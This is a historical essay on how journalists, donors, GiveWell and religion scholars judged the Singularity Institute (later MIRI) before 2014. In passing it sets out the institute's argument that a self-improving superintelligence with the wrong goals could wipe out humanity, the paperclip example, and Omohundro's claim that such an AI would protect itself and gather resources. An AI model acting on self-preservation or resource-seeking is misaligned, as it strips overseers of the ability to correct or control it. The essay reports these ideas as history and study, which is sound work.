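# How outsiders judged the Singularity Institute before 2014

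## The institute and the people who judged it

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was a small American charity concerned with machines more intelligent than people and, for most of its life, with the danger from such machines. Its name refers to the Singularity, a supposed future point when machines become more intelligent than people and change becomes very fast. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then twenty, founded it on 27 July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, who provided the early money. It moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2005 and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, in January 2013. People at the time usually shortened the old name to SIAI or SI.

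Before 2014, journalists, scholars of religion, bloggers, donors and a charity evaluator judged the Singularity Institute. Some thought it was working on the world's most important problem. Others saw it as a futurist sect, or just a badly run charity.

### From building AI to making it safe

In its own history, MIRI says its founders' original goal was to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and that Yudkowsky realized between 2000 and 2003 that such a machine would not automatically share human values.

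The turn was probably less sharp than that suggests. Yudkowsky (2001) was already describing the design features of a benevolent machine in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. The institute's annual tax returns (Forms 990) show a slow change of emphasis, and Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* tracks the changes in wording. Until 2006 the stated purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". From 2007 it was to develop "safe, stable and self-modifying" AI and to foster a research community around it. From 2010 it was to develop the theory of safe self-improving AI and to improve humanity's chances of surviving future technology in general. In the 2013 version the aim was to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact, and building such a machine was the last of four activities, preceded by the words "as necessary".

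The institute never quite gave up its plan to build an AI. In 2001 it launched a programming language, Flare, meant to help create a superhuman AI, but it cancelled the project in 2003. As late as February 2011 its staff described their work as groundwork for building a Friendly AI, a project that might one day cost several million dollars a year. Critics of that period therefore had some grounds for saying either that the institute wanted to build an all-powerful machine or that it mostly wrote essays.

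### The argument

Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, gave the institute's own short case for its work. Holden Karnofsky, co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, became its best-known critic, and Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, wrote out the case as he understood it. Put together, the two versions run like this:

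1. There is some chance that within 20 to 100 years people will build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means a machine far more intelligent than humans in every way that matters.
2. Such a machine could improve its own design, and each improvement would make it better at finding the next. The statistician I. J. Good described this process in 1965 and called it an "intelligence explosion".
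3. The machine would probably have a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes, and would act to make the score as high as possible. Humans would be too weak by comparison to stop it.
4. What humans value is a tiny part of everything a utility function could reward. Without great care from its designers the machine would therefore pursue something else, and would more or less wipe out humanity in doing so.
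5. Somebody has to work out beforehand how to write a utility function that agrees with human interests. The institute called a machine with such a function a Friendly AI, and it meant either to build one or to pass the theory to whoever did.

Karnofsky's list of steps leaves out the second, self-improvement, which is where the institute's own paper starts. He discussed it only later, as a possible reply to one of his objections. This omission matters because the institute's research programme grew out of that step. In 2011 its staff told him that a main question in their theoretical work was how to build something that can keep rewriting its own source code while holding to one overall goal, a problem that hardly arises for a machine that never rewrites itself.

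### People and money

Yudkowsky, a research fellow, was at the institute throughout and wrote much of what outsiders read, but he did not manage it. In a comment under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he said he had known he lacked the ability to run the organization.

Tyler Emerson became executive director in March 2004 and left in early 2009. While he was director, the institute moved to California and started the Singularity Summit, a public conference that it ran from 2006 to 2012. It also won the support of the investor Peter Thiel, who matched donations up to $100,000 in the winter of 2005–06 and then joined the board of advisors. Michael Vassar was president from February 2009 until 2012. Luke Muehlhauser arrived as an intern in April 2011 and was executive director by November, so he had to answer the criticism of 2012.

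The researcher Anna Salamon spoke and wrote on technological forecasting, and the researcher Carl Shulman on machine ethics and AI arms races. Most of the papers and talks that the institute listed for 2009 have one of their names on them. Another large donor was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In the winter of 2010–11, he and Edwin Evans offered to match donations up to $125,000.

The best evidence of the institute's size is an interview with its staff that Karnofsky wrote up in February 2011. The staff put expenses at around $500,000 a year and income over the previous year at $500,000 to $700,000, of which Thiel had given $250,000. The institute had four full-time employees. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000, Vassar $60,000, the chief operating officer Amy Willey about $50,000 and Salamon $36,000. Visiting fellows, who lived at the institute's expense and in some cases received $1,500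 a month, cost about another $15,000 a month. Salaries and fellows together come to about $406,000 a year, which leaves little for anything else, though the Summit slightly more than paid for itself. The staff's figures were estimates given in conversation, but they fit reasonably well with the 2009 budget of $541,080 that Karnofsky later cited.

Little of this money paid for work on AI in a narrow sense. Yudkowsky was turning the Sequences, his long series of essays on reasoning, into two books. Vassar was planning a panel of experts to interpret the scientific literature on subjects such as diet. Salamon and Shulman were looking for places in academia that would publish the institute's ideas. The fellows were working on models of friendliness and on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilizations. Two colleagues were preparing material for a conference on AGI.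 An outsider's opinion of the institute could depend a good deal on which of these people he met.

### The idea, the community and the organization

An outsider's judgment could depend even more on what he thought he was judging. It could be the idea of the Singularity, the community of people who read and wrote LessWrong, or the organization, which had a payroll, tax returns and a list of publications. LessWrong was a discussion site on reasoning that Yudkowsky started in February 2009 from his earlier blog posts.

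The institute was involved in all three and made little effort to keep them separate. It described LessWrong as a key place for recruiting, and many of its visiting fellows had first heard of the institute there. The Summit made the distinctions even less clear. *The Singularity Wars*, a guide for newcomers that Joshua Fox wrote after the institute changed its name, recalls that Summit speakers talked about whatever technology interested them. By appearing on stage, they vouched for the institute's seriousness, though not necessarily for its views.

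The word "Singularity" caused trouble because it had several meanings, of which Fox counts three major ones. Yudkowsky favoured the intelligence explosion. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and author who helped start the Summit, meant accelerating technological change that would transform human life by around the 2040s, and he was mostly optimistic about it. Kurzweil was on the institute's board for a time, though a commenter under Fox's post thought, based on the board minutes, that Kurzweil hadn't known he was a member for most of his term. A reporter who had read Kurzweil and then attended a Summit could easily assume that the institute shared his optimism, when it expected catastrophe by default.

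Reporters tended to come to the institute through the Summit. Reinhart's *SIAI—An Examination* (2011) credits the conference with coverage in *Popular Science*, *Popular Mechanics*, the *Guardian* and *TIME*. Journalists could see a stage, a crowd and a few quotable people, and they mostly judged the idea of the Singularity. Cultural critics and scholars of religion worked from books and essays. They compared belief in the Singularity with older hopes of salvation, and most of them treated the institute as one example of a wider movement. The novelist Greg Egan targeted the community at least as much as the idea in *Zendegi* (2010), which has a "Benign Superintelligence Bootstrap Project" and a character he based partly on Yudkowsky and partly on the economist Robin Hanson.

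Forum critics knew more because they had read Yudkowsky's posts and the arguments underneath them. Many shared his worry about AI, and the critics' complaints were about how he and his supporters talked and behaved. They had less information about the institute's daily work.

Donors judged the institute on very different grounds. Reinhart read eight years of tax returns before deciding to give. He thought the finances looked sound, apart from a theft in 2009, but he could not say how donors would ever check the value of the research. Tallinn backed the idea and trusted the staff, whose intelligence he vouched for after talking with them. Yet in Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), the record of a phone call and the emails that followed, he said that he knew little of the institute's research output and that its most important contribution by far was to have pointed out the problem of Friendly AI.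 Thiel gave more than anyone, but Karnofsky could find no record of Thiel agreeing with the institute's specific views.

GiveWell came closest to judging the organization itself, though not at first. When Karnofsky first wrote about the institute, in GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), he had only read LessWrong and its parent blog and spoken with Vassar. By May 2012 he had interviewed staff, corresponded with Tallinn and read most of the Sequences. In a post that month, he declined to recommend the institute and gave separate verdicts on its arguments, its competence and the reduction of extinction risk as a cause. According to the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, the post became the most upvoted article on LessWrong up to that time.

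Few others kept these things apart, and people often answered criticism of one by defending another. This happened in the comments under the 2010 post. Karnofsky had written that the risks from AI were enormous but that the institute was not a strong opportunity for donors. A reader, Paul Crowley, responded with a question about the cause rather than the organization. He asked Karnofsky to leave aside the specifics of the institute's approach and say whether any charity for people alive today could match one that reduced the risk of extinction even slightly. Karnofsky replied that he agreed with the point taken literally. But he said people often jumped from there to the conclusion that the existing charities deserved support, and he saw "an enormous gulf" between the two.

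The confusion could also hurt the institute. Supporters often told Karnofsky that even a minute chance of success would justify a donation, given the stakes. He called this "Pascal's mugging", after a thought experiment in which a stranger extracts money by promising an enormous reward. When he raised it in the 2011 interview, the staff agreed with him and said that they did not use the argument themselves, though others might use it on their behalf. Anyone who heard the argument on LessWrong and held it against the institute was blaming the staff for something their admirers had said.

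Karnofsky did this too, to some extent. One of his main complaints in 2012 was about a poorly grounded belief in superior rationality among the institute's "staff/supporters/advocates", and he did not distinguish between these groups. Hundreds of people on a website may overrate their own reasoning even if the institute's four employees do not. The complaint counts against the institute only where he ties it to something the institute did, such as whom it hired or whose criticism it took seriously.

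By the end of 2012 the institute considered its name part of the problem. That December it sold the Summit to Singularity University, a separate body that taught and promoted new technology. MIRI (2013) explained that the new name would help avoid confusion between the institute and the university. Researchers had also told the institute that they could feel awkward working for an organization with a narrow or "partisan" name. A reader in the LessWrong discussion *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence* welcomed a name that would not give newcomers "all kinds of weird initial associations".

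### A timeline of the main judgements

The densest run of judgements falls between June 2010 and May 2012, in Vassar's last years as president and Muehlhauser's first months as director.

| Date | Event | Mainly about |
|---|---|---|
| July 2000 | Yudkowsky and the Atkinses found the institute | |
| Winter 2005–06 | Thiel matches donations up to $100,000 | The idea and the organization |
| May 2006 | The *San Francisco Chronicle* presents the first Summit as a coming-out party for transhumanism, the movement that favours using technology to go beyond human biological limits | The idea |
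| November–December 2008 | Hanson debates Yudkowsky on whether a single AI could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world | The idea |
| December 2009 | The third edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on AI mentions Friendly AI and cites Yudkowsky | The idea |
| June 2010 | Egan publishes *Zendegi* | The community |
| June 2010 | GiveWell takes the risk seriously but does not see the institute as a strong opportunity for donors | The organization |
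| August 2010 | Jonah Sinick, a LessWrong contributor, publishes "Existential Risk and Public Relations" | The institute's public statements |
| January 2011 | National Public Radio broadcasts "The Singularity: Humanity's Last Invention?" | The idea |
| February 2011 | Karnofsky interviews the staff | The organization |
| 2011 | Reinhart reviews the tax returns and decides to donate | The organization |
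| May–June 2011 | Karnofsky and Tallinn argue by phone and email | The idea and the organization |
| May 2012 | Karnofsky explains why GiveWell does not recommend the institute | All three |
| January 2013 | The institute becomes MIRI | |
| 2013 | Fox writes that many of his old criticisms of its strategy and administration no longer apply | The organization |

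## How journalists described the institute

Most reporters who wrote about the Singularity Institute did so after a Summit. They usually noticed the optimism of Kurzweil, the event's best-known speaker, but missed the organizers' warning.

### Reports from the Summits

The first Summit took place at Stanford in May 2006. A preview on the Center for Genetics and Society's website described a machine that improves its own programming until nobody can predict it. This description was closer to the institute's own view than some later coverage was.

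Ronald Bailey covered the second Summit for the libertarian magazine *Reason* in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* (2007). He explained the institute's purpose and reported a talk in which Yudkowsky sorted ideas about the Singularity into three schools: Kurzweil's accelerating change, Good's intelligence explosion, and the novelist Vernor Vinge's view that nobody can foresee what greater minds would do.

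Bailey also conveyed the danger, mostly through the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro's argument that a self-improving AI would protect itself, gather resources and so compete with people. Bailey considered leaving such machines to governments but decided that governments were not trustworthy enough and that nobody could stop others from building the machines in secret. Unlike most reporters, he ended by urging everyone to support the institute's efforts to create a friendly AI first.

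Yet even when Bailey described the institute's aim, he wrote that the AI would be "spawned by exponentially accelerating information technology", which is Kurzweil's mechanism. The one doubter he included, Google's research director Peter Norvig, was also disputing Kurzweil's claims. Norvig pointed out that world output had grown at a steady 1.6 percent a year for a century and that life expectancy wasn't accelerating either, but an intelligence explosion doesn't depend on either trend.

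Wendy Grossman's *Guardian* report on the 2008 Summit in San Jose, *Will machines outsmart man?* (2008), did not mention the institute. It began with machines that take off into "recursive self-improvement" but explained the idea through Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns". Grossman listed the speakers' predicted dates alongside their ages and suggested that the dates might be personally significant, since a superhuman intelligence that could cure every disease would offer immortality to anyone still alive. John McCarthy, who had convened the first conference on AI in 1956, called the Singularity "nonsense". Grossman thought the hope of immortality, and the faith that technology could solve every problem, gave the Summit the feel of a religious movement. The only harm from machines that she reported was a forecast that robots would take 50 million jobs, and she did not mention that the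 organizers were worried about human extinction.

By October 2009 the Summit had moved to New York and was drawing more than 800 people. Forbes (2009) reported that a weekend ticket cost $498 and called the speakers "tech soothsayers". It named the institute as the organizer and mentioned that Peter Thiel had given it more than $100,000, but called Kurzweil the Singularity's "main man". *Popular Science* also covered the event. Splice Today's *The Future Will be Binary* (2009) poked fun at a "happy band of technophiles". Ari Schulman of *The New Atlantis*, a journal about technology and society, found the event "rather conventional", with dry talks and PowerPoint slides.

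### John Horgan's mistake

The science writer John Horgan attacked the Singularity more persistently than any other journalist, and for a time he misunderstood what the institute believed. In June 2008 *IEEE Spectrum*, a magazine for engineers, devoted an issue to the Singularity "in all its loopy glory", as the editors wrote in *Waiting for the Rapture*. They looked mainly for contributors who had not publicly taken a side on the idea. They asked Horgan to write about consciousness because he had written a book on how the mind resists explanation.

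Horgan's essay *The consciousness conundrum* (2008) contrasted the views of Singularity enthusiasts, who expected biological and nonbiological intelligence to merge soon, with those of brain specialists, who thought this naive. Gerald Edelman, a Nobel laureate, said that each brain is unique and keeps changing in response to experience, which makes it hard to see what general code an engineer could copy into a machine. Grossman reported that Horgan raised a similar doubt with Kurzweil that autumn, asking whether the neural code behind human reasoning would run on a different substrate. Kurzweil replied that a machine with emotional intelligence would convince people it was conscious, which doesn't really answer the question.

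This was a fair objection to Kurzweil, but Horgan didn't see that it had little to do with the institute's argument, which does not require anyone to copy a brain or merge with a computer. That same year he interviewed Yudkowsky on Bloggingheads.tv, a site for filmed conversations. Years later he admitted in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* that the interview "didn't go well, because I assumed he was a disciple" of Kurzweil.

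In the later interview, Horgan asked Yudkowsky how his views differed from Kurzweil's, and Yudkowsky listed eleven points. Several were about timing. Kurzweil extrapolated from Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Yudkowsky regarded AI as a software problem and thought no such graph could predict when it would be solved. The only threshold he cared about was the point at which an AI becomes capable of strong self-improvement, and nobody knew where that lay. He did not expect the first strong AIs to come out of neuroscience, just as the first airplanes did not look like birds. Most important, he did not think that things would turn out well by default, and he said it was false to tell people they were on course for wonderful times.

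Horgan had also called the Singularity an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy that distracts people from climate change, war and inequality, and he asked Yudkowsky why that was wrong. Yudkowsky answered that you can't forecast facts by psychoanalyzing people, because some people will be escapist whether or not machines can improve themselves. He conceded more on the charge of distraction, saying that the institute's work would turn out to have been unnecessary if self-improvement fizzles or if the methods that control weak AIs also work on strong ones.

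"Escapist" describes a man who expects to live forever better than it describes people who expect extinction unless somebody prevents it. The word still has some basis as a description of the institute, because its members also believed that success would bring something close to paradise.

In his other attacks in these years, Horgan targeted Kurzweil by name. In a 2009 essay, "Science Cult", he worried that smart people were taking Kurzweil's "sci-fi fantasies" seriously and warned of "an apocalyptic cult masquerading as science". The science writer Carl Zimmer, who quoted the essay in Scientific American, called it devastating. Zimmer then went to see the Singularity crowd himself and was tempted to dismiss them all.

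### How the institute encouraged the confusion

Horgan could have read more before the interview, but the institute had made his mistake easy to make. In the institute's short statement of the risk, Yudkowsky and colleagues noted that later authors called Good's intelligence explosion "the Singularity", and a reader who looked up that word would soon find Kurzweil's bestseller. At the 2007 Summit, Yudkowsky carefully separated the three schools and then, according to Bailey, told the audience, "They don't imply each other or require each other, but they support each other." Schulman, quoted in *Singularity Summit Postscript* (2009), says that in 2009 the organizers kept every speaker strictly to schedule except Kurzweil, who ran well over.

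Michael Vassar, the institute's president, added to the confusion. Big Think's *Singularity Summit 2010* took from him the line that you and everyone you love will be "killed by robots", or else "you are going to live forever", which combines the institute's warning with Kurzweil's promise. A year earlier, Vassar had sent rebuttals to a sceptical blog, Weird Things (2009). He was prompted to write by a post about how Kurzweil and his partners made money from futurology, and his first rebuttal dealt mainly with that post.

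Maisonneuve's *The Intelligent Universe* (2010), a magazine feature on the movement, describes how Yudkowsky used to politely attack Kurzweil from the audience at futurist meetings. Yudkowsky would ask whether the Singularity was going to be good or bad and what people could do about it, and Kurzweil had no answer. Shortly before publishing his 2005 book, Kurzweil became an adviser to the institute, and he later joined its board.

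In *Maisonneuve*'s explanation, Kurzweil gained a link to activists, and the institute gained his fame, his connections and the money of his friend Thiel. The claim about the money is doubtful, because Sam Frank reports in *Come With Us If You Want to Live* (*Harper's*, 2015) that Yudkowsky himself met Thiel at a dinner in 2005. *Maisonneuve* also wrongly credits the founding to Yudkowsky and Tyler Emerson, who became executive director only in 2004. The rest of the explanation is plausible, because an obscure charity that wanted to fill a hall had good reason to want Kurzweil on the programme.

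The institute's name caused more confusion once other organizations also used the word "Singularity". Kurzweil headed the new Singularity University, which Google and NASA backed. The NZ Herald described the university and then introduced the institute's 2008 Singularity Summit as another gathering of people who shared Kurzweil's ideas. It also placed the Summit at Stanford instead of San Jose.

In June 2010 the *New York Times* ran a long business feature, *In the Singularity Movement, Humans Are So Yesterday*. It mentioned neither the institute nor Yudkowsky, according to a LessWrong reader who searched the text. The New Atlantis criticized the article for looking only at Kurzweil and Singularity University and for being credulous about both. Horgan called the article "an enormous puff piece" in Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*. One LessWrong user was already starting to think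 that the institute might have to give up the word "Singularity".

On January 31, 2013, the blogger mathbabe published *Singularity Institute and Google*, subtitled "what are their plans?" The post starts from a newspaper interview with Kurzweil and from his new job at Google.

### Longer features

*TIME*'s cover story of February 2011 was called "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal". Both the date and the promise are Kurzweil's.

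*Maisonneuve*'s writer had examined the institute more closely and explained its fear with a now familiar example. A superintelligence built to make paperclips might rearrange all the matter around it, including people, without disliking them. The writer's main concern was political. He or she asked who would choose the machine's values, and was wary of Kurzweil, who advised the US military, and of Thiel. The feature's outside criticism came from the futurist Jamais Cascio, who had spoken at the 2007 Summit. At a rival event in a Manhattan bar, he objected to the "Singularity mythology" of a greater mind that people would join, and he thought its proponents disliked the body and the mess of human politics.

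The same writer was less careful with the institute's reasoning. People at the institute liked to say that Gandhi would refuse a pill that turned him into a killer. The example illustrates that an agent that can rewrite itself has a reason to keep its current goals, whatever they are, so its builders need to get them right at the start. *Maisonneuve* took the example as a naive plan to give machines pacifist values and replied with the death toll of Indian independence.

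The institute's own people sometimes made remarks that could mislead readers about what Friendly AI was meant to prevent. At the 2009 Summit, Ben Goertzel, whom the magazine identified as an institute researcher, said that if it came down to it he "wouldn't hesitate to annihilate myself in favour of some amazing superbeing".

In 2012 some journalists turned from the idea to the people who discussed it. Oliver Burkeman's March column in the *Guardian* was about the habit of answering an easier question than the one asked, a typical LessWrong subject unrelated to AI. In July the *New York Observer* put Nitasha Tiku's "Faith, Hope, and Singularity" on its cover. Tiku wrote about New York's futurists, including the local LessWrong group, with close attention to its members' social and love lives. Yudkowsky called the article tabloid reporting and removed a link to it from LessWrong. Some LessWrong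 readers felt mocked, while others thought it kind by the standards of a gossip paper and noted that almost nothing in it was false.

Frank's report for Harper's came out in January 2015 but describes the summer of 2013. He also came to the institute through Kurzweil. He met Vassar at a New York congress where Kurzweil gave the keynote, and a month later he visited the Berkeley office, where young men lay on beanbags among whiteboards covered in equations. Yudkowsky told him that in the very long run you want to solve the problems of a stable, self-improving, benevolent AI, "and then you want to build one".

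Frank stated the argument accurately, including the point that a machine need not hate people to destroy them. He added that AI researchers had not agreed on whether an intelligence explosion was possible, or whether a team of heroic rationalists was the best defence against one. The institute's revenue passed $1 million for the first time in 2012, and Frank attributed its support to Yudkowsky's rhetorical ability as much as to any technical skill.

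He also spent a long weekend at a workshop run by the Center for Applied Rationality, an associated organization that taught reasoning. His roommate there, a Google scientist who worked on neural networks, called the others the nicest people you could meet, but then asked, "If they were effective, rational people, would they be here?"

### Four articles compared

| Article | Named the institute? | Stated the risk? | Kept Kurzweil apart from it? | Quoted a critic? |
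|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bailey, 2007 | Yes | Yes, mainly through Omohundro | Yes, as one of three schools | Norvig |
| Grossman, 2008 | No | No | No | McCarthy and Horgan |
| Maisonneuve, 2010 | Yes | Yes, with the paperclips | Mostly, but explained the intelligence explosion as Kurzweil's idea | Cascio |
| Harper's, 2015, on a visit in 2013 | Yes | Yes | Yes | The sceptical roommate |

The press offers little evidence either way on the question the institute cared about most, which was whether a very capable machine with the wrong goals would be dangerous. None of the critics in the last column discussed it, so their objections are less reassuring than they look. Norvig doubted that progress in general was speeding up, McCarthy dismissed the whole subject in a word, and Horgan asked about the neural code. Cascio came closest to the institute's argument when he denied that there would be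 any great rupture between humans and machines.

Of the four writers, the three who named the institute also described its warning, and the fourth did neither. This is consistent with the idea that reporters went wrong by never asking who had organized the conference, but four articles are far too few to establish that, and one of them appeared after the period. Two are long features whose writers had talked to Vassar or Yudkowsky, which may be enough to explain the pattern. The table also leaves out *TIME* and the *New York Times*, which had many more readers than *Reason* or *Maisonneuve*.

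## The charge that it was a religion in technical dress

John Horgan and Wendy Grossman thought the Singularity looked like a religion. Between 2007 and 2013, the sociologist James Hughes, the scholar of religion Robert Geraci and Dale Carrico, who taught political theory, also made the comparison, and worked it out at length. Only Carrico had much to say about the institute and its supporters. Hughes and Geraci wrote about Kurzweil and the computer scientist Hans Moravec, and not everything they said applies to the institute.

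None of the three made the strongest case against the institute, but that case is easy to assemble from Hughes's definitions and the institute's own argument. Hughes wrote his essay, *Millennial Tendencies in Response to Apocalyptic Threats*, for Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a collection on disasters that could threaten humanity. He defines millennialism as the expectation that the present world will end, that a perfect one will replace it, and that a redeemer will come to cast down the wicked and raise up the good.

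In the institute's story, a machine far beyond human power would bring either something close to paradise or the death of everyone. Very few people understood the danger, and they needed donations to finish their work in time. In the nineteenth century, William Miller read a timetable for the Second Coming into the Book of Revelation, and his followers would have found most of the institute's story familiar.

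Yudkowsky's remarks to Horgan at least partly answer the charge, because a prophet usually offers a date and a promise, and he offered neither. Hughes reports that most believers in the Singularity "angrily reject" the comparison and say that they are only extrapolating from scientific evidence. That defence suits Kurzweil, who had graphs to extrapolate from, better than Yudkowsky.

Christian millennialists disagree about whether the good ending depends on what people do. Premillennialists think that people cannot affect when the end comes or how it turns out. Postmillennialists think that people must accomplish something particular first. Yudkowsky denied that a good outcome would come regardless of what people did, which brought him closer to the postmillennialists.

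### A joke from a novel

People usually call the comparison "the rapture of the nerds". Many American evangelicals believe that in the Rapture, God will rescue the righteous from the troubles at the end of the world. The joke is generally credited to the novelist Ken MacLeod, though the original wording is slightly different. According to SF Encyclopedia, a character in his novel *The Cassini Division* (1998) says "the Rapture for nerds". Cosma Shalizi quotes the same wording in his review of the novel, *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*.

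MacLeod may not have invented the phrase. In *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (Doctorow, Lebkowsky and Newcomb), an online conversation from September 2012, the novelist Charles Stross recalled MacLeod saying that he had picked it up elsewhere, though Stross could not remember where. *The Cassini Division* is the earliest printed use that any of these writers mentions. Stross and the novelist Cory Doctorow did much to spread the version with "of", which they used as the title of a book. In *Argosy Magazine (with Charlie Stross)* (2004), a note on one of the book's stories, Doctorow says that they "nicked" the title from MacLeod.

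The joke is therefore at least two years older than the institute. Some of its targets recognized themselves at once. In *MacLeod's Cassini Division*, Hanson (2000) told a mailing list of fellow futurists that "people like us are clearly the bad guys in the book". He didn't seem offended and was curious to learn what MacLeod considered their worst crimes.

Doctorow and Stross were not especially hostile either. Doctorow described their book as ambivalent rather than contemptuous and said that parts of the Singularity story excited him as much as they did its promoters. Later writers used the phrase more as a verdict. Popular Science's *The End Is A.I* calls the Singularity "nothing more, or less, than the rapture for nerds", on the grounds that a science fiction writer proposed the idea and that sixty years of AI research had not borne it out. The second reason is a real argument, and it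 doesn't depend on the comparison to the rapture.

### Kurzweil, Moravec and the end of the world

Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, compares the popular books of Moravec and Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. In both, suffering is certain to give way to eternal life. In the ancient texts, good people suffer because of the forces of evil, but God will soon defeat those forces and set up a new kingdom, where the saved will live for ever in purified, angelic bodies. In the modern books, minds suffer because bodies learn slowly, forget quickly and die, but technology will soon let people copy their minds into machines and live for ever in a virtual world. They will also bring back the dead by simulating their personalities.

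Geraci calls this way of thinking "Apocalyptic AI" and says it grew out of the religious culture of the West. His best support is a comparison with Japan. There, he says, Buddhist and Shinto ideas let people see robots as part of a sacred world, and Shinto priests performed rituals when factories first installed them, but nobody had to promise an escape from the body. The contrast is suggestive, but Japan and the United States differ in too many other ways for it to show that religion is the cause.

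Most of his other evidence is about how far the ideas had spread. In his survey of robotics enthusiasts, 30 percent had read at least one of the books. A committee of the US Congress cited Kurzweil and discussed the Singularity in a 2007 report on nanotechnology. More than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places on Singularity University's first graduate programme.

These figures measure attention better than faith, since someone can read Moravec without believing him. Geraci counts the 2008 issue of *IEEE Spectrum* as a sign of the movement's growth, but he acknowledges that most of its contributors thought the Singularity was a long way off at best. When he visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec had worked, many people told him they had never discussed such claims before.

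He also classes transhumanist groups as religious, though most of them call themselves philosophical or scientific. He uses the historian David Chidester's definition of religion as negotiating what it means to be human in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. That definition is broad enough to include much philosophy and most science fiction.

Geraci credits the writers he studies with intellectual honesty about their spiritual aims, and he thinks their promises matter whether or not they are plausible. He was not trying to debunk anyone. Kurzweil made the comparison to religion easy by describing his own work as a "spiritual quest" and writing about the need for a new religion.

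The article doesn't discuss the Singularity Institute. It mentions Ben Goertzel, whom *Maisonneuve* had identified as a researcher there, only as a co-founder of an online course. Much of the parallel doesn't fit the institute, because its argument doesn't depend on uploading minds or raising the dead, and it doesn't guarantee a happy ending. The part that does fit, in which something superhuman suddenly ends the world as we know it, is less distinctively Christian.

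Hughes, who writes about many of the same people, quotes Moravec's warning that something faster may eat humans who stay too long on "slow Earth", and compares it to the evangelical story of the people "left behind". He notes that Kurzweil included a joke photograph in *The Singularity Is Near* that shows him holding a sign with the book's title, like a street prophet. Some futurists welcomed the comparison to religion. John Smart, who ran a foundation for the study of accelerating change, liked to point out how much his forecast resembled the theology of the Jesuit Teilhard de Chardin.

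Hughes was himself part of the movement. Cannon (2008), in *James Hughes on Apocalypticism and Millennialism*, describes him as a director of the World Transhumanist Association. To help people think clearly about real risks, Hughes listed four mistakes that millennial thinking encourages: excessive optimism, excessive pessimism, the belief that nothing people do will matter, and the "messianic" belief that one person, group or project has a unique part to play in history.

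Kurzweil is open to the charges of optimism and fatalism. The institute, which Hughes doesn't mention, is more open to the charges of pessimism and messianism, because it expected disaster by default and long hoped to build the machine that would prevent it. Hughes adds that all four mistakes lead people to undervalue ordinary politics. This was partly true of the institute, which put its hopes in a theory rather than in laws, although Shulman did write about AI arms races.

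### Goals or professions of faith

Carrico taught at Berkeley and wrote a blog about the politics of technology. By October 2007, when he posted *Why Pay Attention to Marginal Techno Discourses?*, he was having "heated exchanges" with transhumanists. In *From Future Shock to Future Fatigue* (2008) he named Yudkowsky and the blogger Michael Anissimov, with whom he argued regularly, as examples of "hard-core" futurists. He called such people Robot Cultists and counted the Singularity Institute among their organizations.

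Carrico's critique started from three aims that he called superlatives: superintelligence, superlongevity and superabundance. In an academic version, *Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains* (2013), he replaced superlongevity with "supercapacitation", meaning greatly enhanced powers of every kind, often including a very long life.

Carrico argues that each superlative starts as an ordinary problem. Programmers try to make software secure and easy to use, researchers try to improve medicine, and governments try to look after people's welfare. Believers inflate these problems until the solutions resemble the traditional attributes of God. Omniscience becomes superintelligence (here he mentions Friendly AI by name), omnipotence becomes supercapacitation, and perfect goodness becomes superabundance, a world so rich that people no longer have to decide who gets what.

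The parallel with the institute is closer than Carrico makes it. Wealth is not much like goodness, but the institute's word "Friendly" does refer to benevolence. Yudkowsky hoped for a machine that would know and do far more than any human and would also be good.

Anissimov happily accepted the list, calling the three superlatives "a perfect summary of what we want and need". He thought reaching them would be very hard, but that it seemed inevitable as long as civilization kept progressing and didn't destroy itself. It might not happen in his lifetime, but he saw no reason not to try.

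Carrico replied that nobody can achieve the superlatives because they are not really goals. A goal changes what a person does next. Hoping to live for thousands of years doesn't help anyone solve a particular medical problem, nor does expecting a superintelligence help anyone fix a security hole in a network. He thought people said these things to show they belonged to a group, much as a congregation does when it says "let's pray for guidance".

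He also argued that Anissimov faced a dilemma. If superlongevity just means better medicine, almost everyone already favours it and nobody needs to join a movement. If it means something more, medical researchers aren't working on it, and believers can't claim the researchers' credibility.

The dilemma is a good reply to anyone who presents the superlatives as a slightly bolder version of normal science. The claim that they make no difference to conduct is harder to apply to the institute. Whatever the merits of its research on self-rewriting machines, some of its staff did decide what to do next based on their belief in superintelligence. Carrico also complained that serious peer-reviewed publications did not cite people like Yudkowsky. Russell and Norvig's textbook did cite him in 2009, though a textbook is not quite the kind of publication Carrico meant.

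Carrico was an atheist who said he objected to faith only when it was passed off as science. His deeper objection was political, and drew on the philosopher Hannah Arendt's idea that politics is how people with different and often incompatible hopes share a world. He believed that particular tools help some people and harm others, and that everyone affected should have a say in them. He rejected the idea of "technology" in general, advancing towards a destination, and thought that talking about "The Future", as if there were only one, was a way to avoid debating whom those tools help and harm.

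P2P Foundation's *The necessary critique of transhumanism* reprinted a summary in which he added that such talk feeds on panic as well as greed, and that it helps powerful interests claim to know best and get around democratic debate. He applied this criticism to talk of "existential risk", meaning a risk of human extinction or permanent ruin, because he thought it steered decisions towards corporations and the military.

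This objection applies directly to the institute, and it doesn't depend on comparing the Singularity to a religion. A small private group that hoped to choose the goals of an all-powerful machine had an obvious problem of consent, as *Maisonneuve*'s writer also saw. But Carrico's politics give no reason to think the danger is small, and if the danger is real, the public needs to debate it too.

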